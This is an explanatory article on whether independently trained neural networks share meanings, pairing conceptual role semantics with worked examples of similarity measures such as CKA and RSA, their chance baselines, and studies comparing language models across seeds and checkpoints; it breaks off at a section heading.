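# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks as evidence of shared meaning

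## What it would mean for two neural networks to share a meaning

When neural networks are trained separately, inputs that lie close together inside one tend to lie close together inside another, and a simple mathematical map can often convert the first network's internal states into the second's. Researchers call this representational convergence. They have reported it between two training runs of the same design, between language models from different companies, and between networks that process text and those that process images. Some researchers take it as evidence that the networks share something like meanings. The strength of that evidence depends on how much similarity remains after correcting for chance, where the similarity comes from, and what a meaning is.

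*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, traces this question to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people had different experiences of colour. Psychologists have to infer a person's inner states from behaviour, whereas researchers can read every number inside an artificial network. But nobody has settled what two networks' numbers must have in common for the networks to count as alike. *Mind over metrics*, in The Transmitter, laments the same gap in neuroscience.

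### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network is a calculation done in steps, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and sends the results to the next layer. Each position in the list is called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain, and its value for a given input is called its activation. The weights start random, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit the training data. For a language model, this means predicting well how a text continues.

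The representation of an input at a layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for it. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, often thousands. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that "representation" is used here in an engineering sense, to mean an internal encoding that the network can operate on. Philosophers of mind require more. For them, a state that correlates with dogs represents dogs only if it also plays the right kind of role in the system. The engineering sense is the safer starting point because it leaves open whether the vector means anything.

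We can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron of one network need not correspond to the fifth neuron of another. A toy case with two neurons shows the problem.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| "kitten" | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| "truck" | (−5, 5) | (−7, −1) |

In network A, the first neuron holds 5 for both animals and −5 for the vehicle, so it looks like an animal detector. Network B has no such neuron, and neither of its two neurons gives "cat" and "kitten" the same value. But B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by about 53 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The rotation preserves all the distances, so in both networks "cat" and "kitten" are 5 apart, "kitten" and "truck" are 10 apart, and "cat" and "truck" are about 11.2 apart. B's two neurons together also contain the animal detector, because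 multiplying the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the two, gives 5, 5 and −5 again. Since the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, it can extract exactly the same information from B's vectors as from A's, even though the coordinates differ.

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but a direct comparison required knowing which model unit corresponds to which recording channel. Their method instead compares the pattern of distances between each system's responses to different inputs. Several such measures are now in use, including centered kernel alignment (CKA). Alignment here means the degree to which two networks' representations of the same inputs match under a stated measure or class of maps, not the alignment of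 AI with human goals.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) observe that if you train the same algorithm twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but a simple transformation will still relate one whole set of vectors to the other. They conclude that a vector carries information only through its relations to all the other vectors. In real networks, a simple transformation relates the two sets only approximately, and how closely has to be measured.

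### How independent two training runs can be

"Independently trained" means only that the networks came out of separate runs. What differed between the runs can be a little or a lot.

| What differs | What the runs may still share |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which sets the starting weights | Data, order of the data, size, architecture |
| Order of the data | The same examples, size, architecture |
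| Size | Data, general design |
| Architecture, the plan of the layers | Data, and often the training task |
| Data | Language, subject matter, the people who produced it |
| Modality, such as text or images | The world described or photographed, and who chose what to record |

Each kind of difference between two networks rules out one possible explanation for a match. If two networks that differ only in seed agree, the agreement isn't an accident of their starting weights, but a network with another architecture might still have learned different representations. Two companies' language models usually differ in seed, data order, size and details of architecture, so a match between them looks impressive.

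The networks differ much less in their training data. Developers of large language models draw heavily on the same public web, so the same encyclopedia articles, news stories, forum threads and computer code can turn up in every large collection. Similarly, two opinion polls that telephone many of the same households will tend to agree, but their agreement is poor evidence about the country. Removing duplicate documents would not fully solve the problem, because two collections of English text with no page in common still put "kitten" near "purr" and "truck" near "road". Training one network on images and another on text doesn't guarantee independence either, since people both take the photographs and write the text. Ramidi and Scharp raise the possibility that whatever structure all these networks share reflects the human and earthly conditions under which anyone gathers data.

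### Meaning as conceptual role

If two networks match, concluding that they share a meaning still requires a theory of meaning, preferably one on which a system's internal organisation matters. Conceptual role semantics is the obvious candidate. It holds that a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in the thinking of the system that has it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept *vixen* is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen".

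Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives the version most relevant to networks. He defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, and more generally in the way it combines with other expressions to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. For example, an internal sentence that links FELIX IS A CAT to FELIX IS AN ANIMAL expresses "if … then" provided that it has the right effects: given FELIX IS A CAT, the system tends to write down FELIX IS AN ANIMAL; given FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write down FELIX IS NOT A CAT; and when asked whether Felix is an animal, it starts to search for FELIX IS A CAT. Conceptual role excludes effects that have no bearing on inference or decision, such as an activation vector's contribution to warming the chip that computes it.

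Block (1997), in the encyclopedia article *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explicitly applies the theory to symbols inside a computer as well as a brain. He also counts as part of a state's role both what it actually does and what it would have done had the stimuli or the other states been different. This matters a good deal for neural networks, because a researcher can test it by altering the activations and observing what changes downstream. A table of distances between unaltered activations leaves that information out.

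The theory's defenders disagree about how far a conceptual role extends. Block limits it roughly to what happens inside the skin. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, extends it to things in the world, including past and future ones, so that the concept of green involves green objects and the unripe fruit that greenness signals. Block adds a separate factor for reference because of Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When Block and his physical duplicate there each notice that their trousers are on fire, each thinks "water puts out fires" and jumps into the nearest pool. The thought's role is the same in both cases and explains the jump, but Block is thinking about H2O and his duplicate about XYZ. Block therefore splits meaning into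 an internal aspect, which conceptual role supplies, and an external aspect, which depends on what the representation refers to.

### The holism worry

If a representation's meaning depends on its connections to other representations, a theory of meaning has to say which connections count. When one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another does not, it is unclear whether they mean different things by TIGER. The same question arises if they differ over the inference from TIGER to ANIMAL. Block calls the sameness of conceptual roles *the* crucial question for his theory and does not claim to have answered it. One could count only the inferences that seem to hold by definition, but many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a principled line between those and the rest. Block also argues that this restriction would make the role of "cat" no different from the role of "dog",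 because it would exclude everything that is merely probable about cats, such as purring.

If instead every connection counts, the result is holism. Margolis and Laurence argue that small changes in one part of a system are then likely to alter meanings throughout, so different individuals are likely never to mean the same thing. Block (1998) explains in *Holism* that changing one's mind also becomes puzzling, because the claim a person now rejects would not mean the same thing as the claim they used to accept.

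This worry applies to real neural networks, since two runs from different seeds end with different weights nearly everywhere. By the strict holist standard, the two networks could not share a single meaning, and a network might not even keep its own meanings from one training step to the next. Representational convergence interests philosophers because it suggests that whole systems of connections might be alike even though no single connection is.

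Holists can accommodate such a result. Block proposes replacing the choice between same and different meaning with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. He offers no way to compute the degrees. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, accepts holism outright and comes closer to a procedure. On his account, two items play the same role when both map onto the same item in a pattern the two systems share. He quotes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who held that one could rename every term in an enormous knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, and then use the connections between terms and knowledge of the world to work out each original name. Rapaport works with symbolic systems, but he claims that his argument doesn't depend on this and would apply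 equally to a network of neurons.

Paul Churchland applied the idea to neural networks, proposing that the contents of their states be compared by relative position in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that similarly placed states can still mean different things.

An alignment score may therefore be part of the missing measure of similarity, but it compares positions, whereas Block's theory is about inferences and uses.

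### Four claims and one argument

When someone reports that two networks "have the same representations", the report may amount to any of four claims:

- The representations can be aligned: a stated measure finds a match, or a simple map carries one set of vectors onto the other.
- One network can use the other's representations: its later layers still do their job when fed the other's vectors through a small trained map.
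- The representations play the same conceptual role: they enter into the same inferences and uses, including those that would occur under other circumstances.
- The representations refer to the same things in the world.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it. If the later layers of toy network B gave no weight to the combination that separates animals from vehicles, the two networks' vectors would still align perfectly, but the distinction would affect only A's output. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers comparing image-recognition networks with primate brains can similarly draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from similar geometry. Representations can also be usable without having a shared role. If the only test is sorting animals from vehicles, a map that preserves only that distinction will pass.

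Shared reference needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose one network is trained on Earth's writings and an identical network on Twin Earth's, which match letter for letter. The two networks would have the same vectors and use them in the same ways, yet if their vectors for "water" refer to anything, they refer to different substances. Some words have no referent to share. Ramidi and Scharp note that "dragon" sits near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese, although no dragons exist to explain the similarity. Landau and Keren add a difficulty that Fodor raised. If dogs activate a certain state, and so does an occasional horse in bad light, correlation alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Two networks prone to the same confusion would align very well, but their alignment would not settle which of these the state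 represents. Representations with different roles can also share a referent, as with "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same Roman.

With the claims separated, the argument from convergence to shared meaning can take a definite form:

1. Independently trained networks have representations that align beyond chance.
2. What aligns includes how the representations are used.
3. Shared architecture and shared data statistics do not fully explain the alignment.

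So the networks share meanings.

"Meanings" here has to be read as conceptual roles, and "share" as being similar to some degree, because the premises don't cover reference and no two networks are identical. Even on this reading, the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation rather than a logical consequence of the premises. It is weaker when the alignment is slight, limited to geometry, or easy to trace to a common source.

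Philosophers are most likely to dispute the relevance of the premise about architecture and data. Ramidi and Scharp think that networks align because patterns in human experience cause patterns in how words, pixels and sounds occur together, and that this causal history also gives words their meaning. If they are right, tracing alignment to shared data would show that the networks inherited their meanings from the same people, and agreement between the networks would count for much less as independent confirmation. Landau and Keren are more skeptical. They argue that unless someone shows what the matching states do inside each network, the evidence fits the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They make this argument against the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge because they all model one underlying reality,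 but the argument applies equally to the claim that two networks mean the same thing by "cat".

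## How the similarity of two representations is measured

To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same set of inputs, such as a thousand sentences. At the layer of interest, each network produces a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Corresponding rows must come from the same input, but the networks may have different numbers of neurons. A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single number. Researchers have proposed dozens of such measures, and the choice matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that popular measures disagree even about whether two networks that differ only in random seed have learned similar representations.

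### Three measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues devised for brain recordings, starts from distances. For every pair of inputs i and j, let d(i, j) be the distance between their vectors in the first network and e(i, j) the distance in the second. Then:

RSA = the correlation between d(i, j) and e(i, j) over all pairs of inputs

The researcher chooses the kind of distance and the kind of correlation. Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

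Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, starts from inner products. First subtract each neuron's average from its column, so that every column averages zero. Then take the inner product of every pair of rows: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. If K(i, j) is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first network and L(i, j) is the same thing in the second, then:

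Linear CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

Each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. CKA lies between 0 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products when each is written out as one long vector. Linear CKA uses plain inner products. Other versions use a function that decreases with distance, and if it decreases quickly, only pairs of inputs that lie close together contribute much.

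Neighbour overlap discards nearly all of this detail. Let P(i) be the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and Q(i) the k nearest in the second. Then:

Neighbour overlap = the average over all i of |P(i) ∩ Q(i)| / k

In words, it is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common.

### Four inputs worked by hand

Two new toy networks receive the same four inputs. Network A places dog at (2, 1), cat at (2, −1), car at (−2, 1) and truck at (−2, −1). Its first neuron separates animals from vehicles, and its second separates dog from cat and car from truck. Network C has one neuron, which holds 1 for dog and cat and −1 for car and truck, so no later layer could distinguish a dog from a cat using C's output.

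| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in C | Inner product in A | Inner product in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat; car and truck | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| dog and car; cat and truck | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| dog and truck; cat and car | 4.47 | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| each input with itself | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

For RSA, we correlate the two columns of distances over the six pairs of different inputs. The Pearson correlation is 0.98. (The Spearman correlation is 0.87, because C has ties where A has an order.)

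For CKA, every pair of different inputs counts twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i), and each input counts once with itself. The products of A's inner products and the matching ones from C add up to 64. The squares of A's inner products add up to 272, and those of C's to 16, so CKA is 64 / √(272 × 16), or 0.97. For neighbour overlap with k = 1, both networks have cat as the nearest neighbour of dog and truck as the nearest neighbour of car, so the score is 1.

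All three measures therefore rate C as a near-perfect match for A, although C has lost one of A's two distinctions. Neighbour overlap does not detect the loss because cat is the nearest thing to dog whether the two are 2 apart or 0 apart. CKA is barely affected because it gives extra weight to directions with more variation. The squares of A's first column add up to 16 and those of its second column to 4, so the distinction between dog and cat accounts for a fifth of the total variation. CKA squares these sums, to 256 and 16, which reduces the second column's share to a seventeenth. When one network keeps only some of another's directions, CKA is the square root of the share those directions have after squaring, here √(256/272).

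### What each measure ignores

Any measure has to ignore some differences, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by a change it ignores. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what counts as "the same representation". The table includes an older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate best with each other.

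| Change to one network's vectors | RSA (ordinary distance) | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting them all | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Multiplying them all by one positive number | Same score | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Applying any invertible linear map | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same score |

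Neighbour overlap also ignores any distortion, however severe, that leaves each input with the same neighbours. RSA scores depend on the choice of distance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) notes that rotating the vectors can change the score if distance is based on the correlation between them, as is common in neuroscience.

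The dispute is mostly about the last row. An invertible linear map is one that another linear map can undo, and it may stretch some directions more than others. Suppose we multiply network A's second column by 10, so that dog moves to (2, 10) and cat to (2, −10). The nearest neighbour of dog is now car. Between the original and stretched versions of A, CKA is 0.28, neighbour overlap is 0 and RSA is −0.32, but CCA still gives a perfect match. Dividing the next layer's weights for the second neuron by 10 would leave the network's output unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues report that other researchers have used this argument to say that a good measure should ignore every invertible linear map.

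Kornblith and colleagues reject the argument that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that such a measure generally gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Intuitively, with enough dimensions, a linear map can move each input's vector anywhere, so all arrangements of the vectors are equivalent. They also note that stretching matters during training, because gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, tends to learn first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks with different seeds have similar directions of large variation, and a measure that ignores stretching would discard this similarity.

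The stretched network counts as the same as A if the question is whether a next layer could extract the same information from both, but not if the question is whether both networks represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Even ignoring rotation can be a mistake. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes have fixed interpretations, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". A rotation would mix these scales together.

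### The layer-matching test

Earlier studies had suggested that the middle layers of networks trained from different random seeds had little in common. To find out whether this result was due to the similarity measures used, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each from a different seed. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another copy. They reasoned that, under a good measure, this should be the layer at the same depth.

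Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's, and 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA. This result did much to establish CKA, but the gap was smaller on transformers, the design behind today's language models, where all the measures did reasonably well. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. Passing it doesn't show that a CKA of 0.9 means two layers have nearly everything in common.

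### Similarity does not carry over from pair to pair

Suppose network S places the four inputs at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). One network keeps only the first column of S, and another keeps only the second. Each has a CKA of 0.71 with S, but their CKA with each other is 0. The first separates animals from vehicles and the second separates dog and car from cat and truck, so neither distinction helps predict the other.

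If two language models each resemble a large reference model, they may still have little in common with each other. Ding and colleagues point out that dissimilarity scores of this kind need not behave like distances, where two points close to a third can't be far from each other. Because CKA is a cosine, we can calculate the lowest score the two models could have with each other. A score of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and two such angles can add up to a right angle, which is a score of 0. If two networks each score 0.9 with a third, they must score at least 0.62 with each other, and if each scores 0.97, at least 0.88.

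### What unrelated networks score

The argument from convergence to shared meaning starts from alignment beyond chance, so we need to know how much alignment chance produces. If two networks are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's k nearest neighbours in the second network. Each neighbour from the first network therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the second, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that this is the average neighbour-overlap score. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01. In the example with dog, cat, car and truck, it is a third.

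CKA has a much higher chance baseline when the layers are wide and the inputs few. Fill two tables with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, for n inputs and d neurons:

- The inner product of an input's vector with itself is a sum of d squares, so it comes to about d. There are n of these entries.
- The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of d products that tend to cancel. It averages 0, but its square averages d. There are about n² of these entries.
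- In the numerator of CKA, the entries for different vectors average out to zero, because the two networks are unrelated. The n self-entries contribute d × d each, which makes nd².
- In the denominator, each network's squares add up to about nd² + n²d.

The score for pure noise is therefore about nd² / (nd² + n²d), which simplifies to d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the score is about 0.8. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula that also covers layers of different widths. For equal widths, it gives d/(n + d + 1), which is nearly the same.

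The inflation comes from the self-entries, which are the inner products of each vector with itself. These are positive in both networks, so they agree even if the networks have nothing else in common. RSA uses only pairs of different inputs, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width. Researchers can correct CKA by leaving out the self-entries and adjusting the averages accordingly. This "debiased" CKA can fall slightly below zero.

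Width also inflates CKA when two networks really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider random data whose true CKA, the value with unlimited inputs, is below 1. They prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the layers get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value is. CKA can therefore rise with model size merely because bigger models have wider layers.

Real activations usually inflate CKA less than noise of the same width, because they vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. The derivation above still works if we replace the width d by an effective dimension:

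D = (sum of the variances along all directions)² / (sum of their squares)

D equals the full width when all the variances are equal, but is much smaller when a few directions dominate. A layer of 4,096 neurons with an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance baseline of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.8 if D were the full width. Width still matters in trained networks, though. Gröger and colleagues compared trained image networks of different widths within the same families on 1,024 images, and the score needed to beat chance rose with width (a correlation of 0.88).

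The bias in ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) can mislead people working with real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when network and brain responses to the same picture were paired than when the pairings were shuffled. Debiased CKA was about zero after shuffling and small but positive for some brain areas with the correct pairings. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas best match early network layers.

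Neighbour overlap has a low baseline that doesn't depend on width, but measures that focus on close neighbours may depend more on which inputs are chosen. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports a test that recomputed CKA on many random subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises short distances still varied somewhat more with 30,000.

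### Picking the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2.

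Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises their highest similarity score by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so this inflation is smaller than it would be if the comparisons were independent, but it doesn't disappear. Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of random numbers and found that the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Deeper models also tend to have wider layers, so the inflation from depth and the inflation from width both favour large models.

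### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one correction for both problems, which works with any measure that has a known maximum. It compares the real score with scores from the same data after shuffling:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's table, so that its vector for one input now sits opposite the first network's vector for another. Compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
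3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold t that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, t is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. If s is no higher than t, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (s − t) / (1 − t), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a raw CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26. Although the raw scores are far apart, each exceeds its chance threshold by about a quarter of the distance between that threshold and the maximum score of 1.

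If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network and records the highest score across all pairs. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best one reintroduces the inflation. When Gröger and colleagues recalibrated published comparisons of vision and language models this way, neighbour overlap kept its upward trend with model ability far better than CKA did.

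The example with dog, cat, car and truck fails this test. Four inputs can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so about a third of all shuffles pair dog with cat again and reproduce the CKA of 0.97. The threshold is then 0.97 and the calibrated score is 0, which means that with so few inputs even a near-perfect match is no evidence of alignment.

Two networks can pass the shuffling test while having little in common. Shuffling estimates the similarity expected if their responses were unrelated, and almost any shared sensitivity will exceed that. Two language models that responded only to sentence length would pass easily. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as ten photographs each of a hundred animals, the shuffling has to preserve the groups, or the threshold may be wrong.

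### Testing the measures against behaviour

Ding and colleagues proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and respond little to changes that don't. They tested this on copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in random seed. CCA responded too much to the seed. Under a weighted version called PWCCA, the seventh layer of one copy was further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer in its own network.

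CKA had the opposite fault. The researchers took BERT's last layer and deleted its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then measured how much they could delete before the altered layer differed from the original by more than the same layer differs between two networks trained from different random seeds. They also tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one network's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

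| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CKA result is an example of the dog-and-cat problem in a real network, because most of the information the probe needed lay in directions with too little variance to affect the score much. Across a wider set of tests, Ding and colleagues found Procrustes the most consistent measure, though CKA was slightly better at tracking differences between layers. None of the measures predicted well how models trained from different random seeds would handle unusual test sentences, such as ones built around antonyms or numbers, and the rank correlations stayed below 0.25.

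A low score can be just as misleading. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2023) found that it was often easy to alter networks' representations in ways that changed their CKA but preserved the networks' behaviour. One weakness behind this result, as Murphy and colleagues summarise it, is that moving a subset of the inputs' vectors together can shift CKA considerably. Model stitching avoids this problem by feeding one network's vectors into another's later layers and directly testing whether those layers can use them.

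Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem in general either. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for text, images and graphs (data about connected items, such as users of a website). Some tests checked whether similarity scores tracked differences in accuracy or output, others checked whether the scores could sort models into known groups, and one checked whether nearby layers scored as more similar than distant ones. No measure did well consistently. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but largely failed to order those of an image network. CKA ordered the layers of both well, but among BERT models its scores had almost no correlation with differences in accuracy (−0.06) and a moderate one with differences in output (0.48).

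## How alike language models are across seeds, checkpoints, sizes and makers

Alignment should be easiest to find between networks that differ only in their random seed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for it in four copies of an image classifier with different starting weights. They matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose activations correlated best with its own over a large set of photographs. In the first layer, the correlations of these pairs ranged from about 0.3 to near 1, so some neurons had a near-perfect match while others had no real counterpart.

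Groups of neurons often matched where single neurons did not. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover the variation in human faces while another uses five. The sixth neuron would then have no match, even though both networks hold the same information about faces.

### Language models that differ in seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated training of language models using 50 runs of Pythia, a family of small open models. The runs cover ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable weights). All the models learned from the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so comparing seeds can't separate the two effects.

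Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations for seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment. They found that the probes' performance followed much the same course in every seed and concluded that the representations remain similar. This is weaker evidence than a direct alignment score, because probes could separate nouns from verbs equally well in two networks that differ in which nouns lie close together.

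Models trained from different seeds often gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each of four options is equally common, this means two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) compares 25 models that use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer design from OpenAI. Five models, each with a different seed, were trained on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories (TinyStories), Python programs, C functions, and those same functions in assembly and in machine code. All the models processed the same 243 English sentences, each with its preceding text. The table gives the linear CKA between models, averaged over the last eight layers.

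| Models compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Two seeds, both trained on TinyStories | 0.90 |
| Two seeds, both trained on machine code | 0.86 |
| Two seeds, both trained on C | 0.81 |
| Two seeds, both trained on Python | 0.71 |
| Two seeds, both trained on assembly | 0.69 |
| Two untrained networks | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| TinyStories and the code models | about 0.51 |
| Python and C | 0.50 |
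| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

Parra did not calibrate these scores by shuffling, but we can estimate the score expected by chance. The TinyStories models have an effective dimension of about 26, so the formula for unrelated data gives roughly 26 / (243 + 26), or 0.1. The true threshold is probably higher, because sentences from one passage share much of their preceding text, but a score of 0.90 is still far above it.

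The untrained networks are a stricter baseline because they already score 0.67. They share an architecture and a tokenizer, which makes them similar before any training. Training on TinyStories closes about 70% of the gap between 0.67 and a perfect score, but training on Python closes only about 12%.

The machine-code models' representations of English sentences have only about three effective dimensions, so two of these models can get a high score even though neither distinguishes much between the sentences. All the pairs trained on different texts score below the untrained pair, so in this experiment, training on different data made networks less alike. However, the test sentences were English prose, and the code models might look more alike on code.

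*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 across three seeds. These correlations compare the pattern of similarities between layers in each model, so they don't measure alignment between the seeds' representations. Two models can both have a fifth layer that closely resembles their sixth and still arrange sentences differently within those layers.

### Is the difference between seeds just a rotation?

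*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. McCann tested this on the residual streams of nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it in the activations, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds when it reconstructs them. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is. It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average vector.

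An autoencoder trained on one seed failed on the others, with average scores as low as −2.11. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, using one batch of text, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

A high recovery score may mean only that the rotation has lined up the directions in which the activations vary most. In a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, McCann found that random vectors with the same averages and covariances as the real activations also scored between 0.94 and 0.98.

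A stricter test is whether the same features become active on the same tokens. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds from nearly 0 to between 0.25 and 0.44. So the rotation recovers real correspondences on particular inputs, but much of the difference between seeds remains.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training. Two checkpoints from one run are not independently trained, because the later one developed from the earlier one through further training. Comparing them shows how far representations can move during a single run.

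McCann compared a Pythia model at step 3,000 of training with its final version at step 143,000. At the third layer, an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other. A fitted rotation raised the score to 0.73; the autoencoder scored 0.91 on its own checkpoint. Someone who applied the autoencoder without the rotation might conclude that the model had replaced all its features during training.

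The size of a rotation R can also be measured by its distance from I, the map that changes nothing. The square of that distance is 2d − 2 × (the sum of R's diagonal entries), where d is the number of dimensions. For a random rotation, that sum averages about zero, so the distance is close to √(2d), or 32 in Pythia's 512 dimensions. McCann's rotations between seeds average 31.99. The rotation between the two checkpoints measures 16.8, so the model had moved a long way from its earlier coordinates but had kept some of them.

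The directions that probes use seem to move mostly early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between the directions from successive checkpoints. It rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees. The angle roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, so some of the later stability may reflect smaller steps.

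Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It can turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so close alignment between their representations is not evidence of convergence. Researchers compare the two mainly to see what fine-tuning changed, which requires looking at particular features as well as whole layers.

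### Different sizes and different makers

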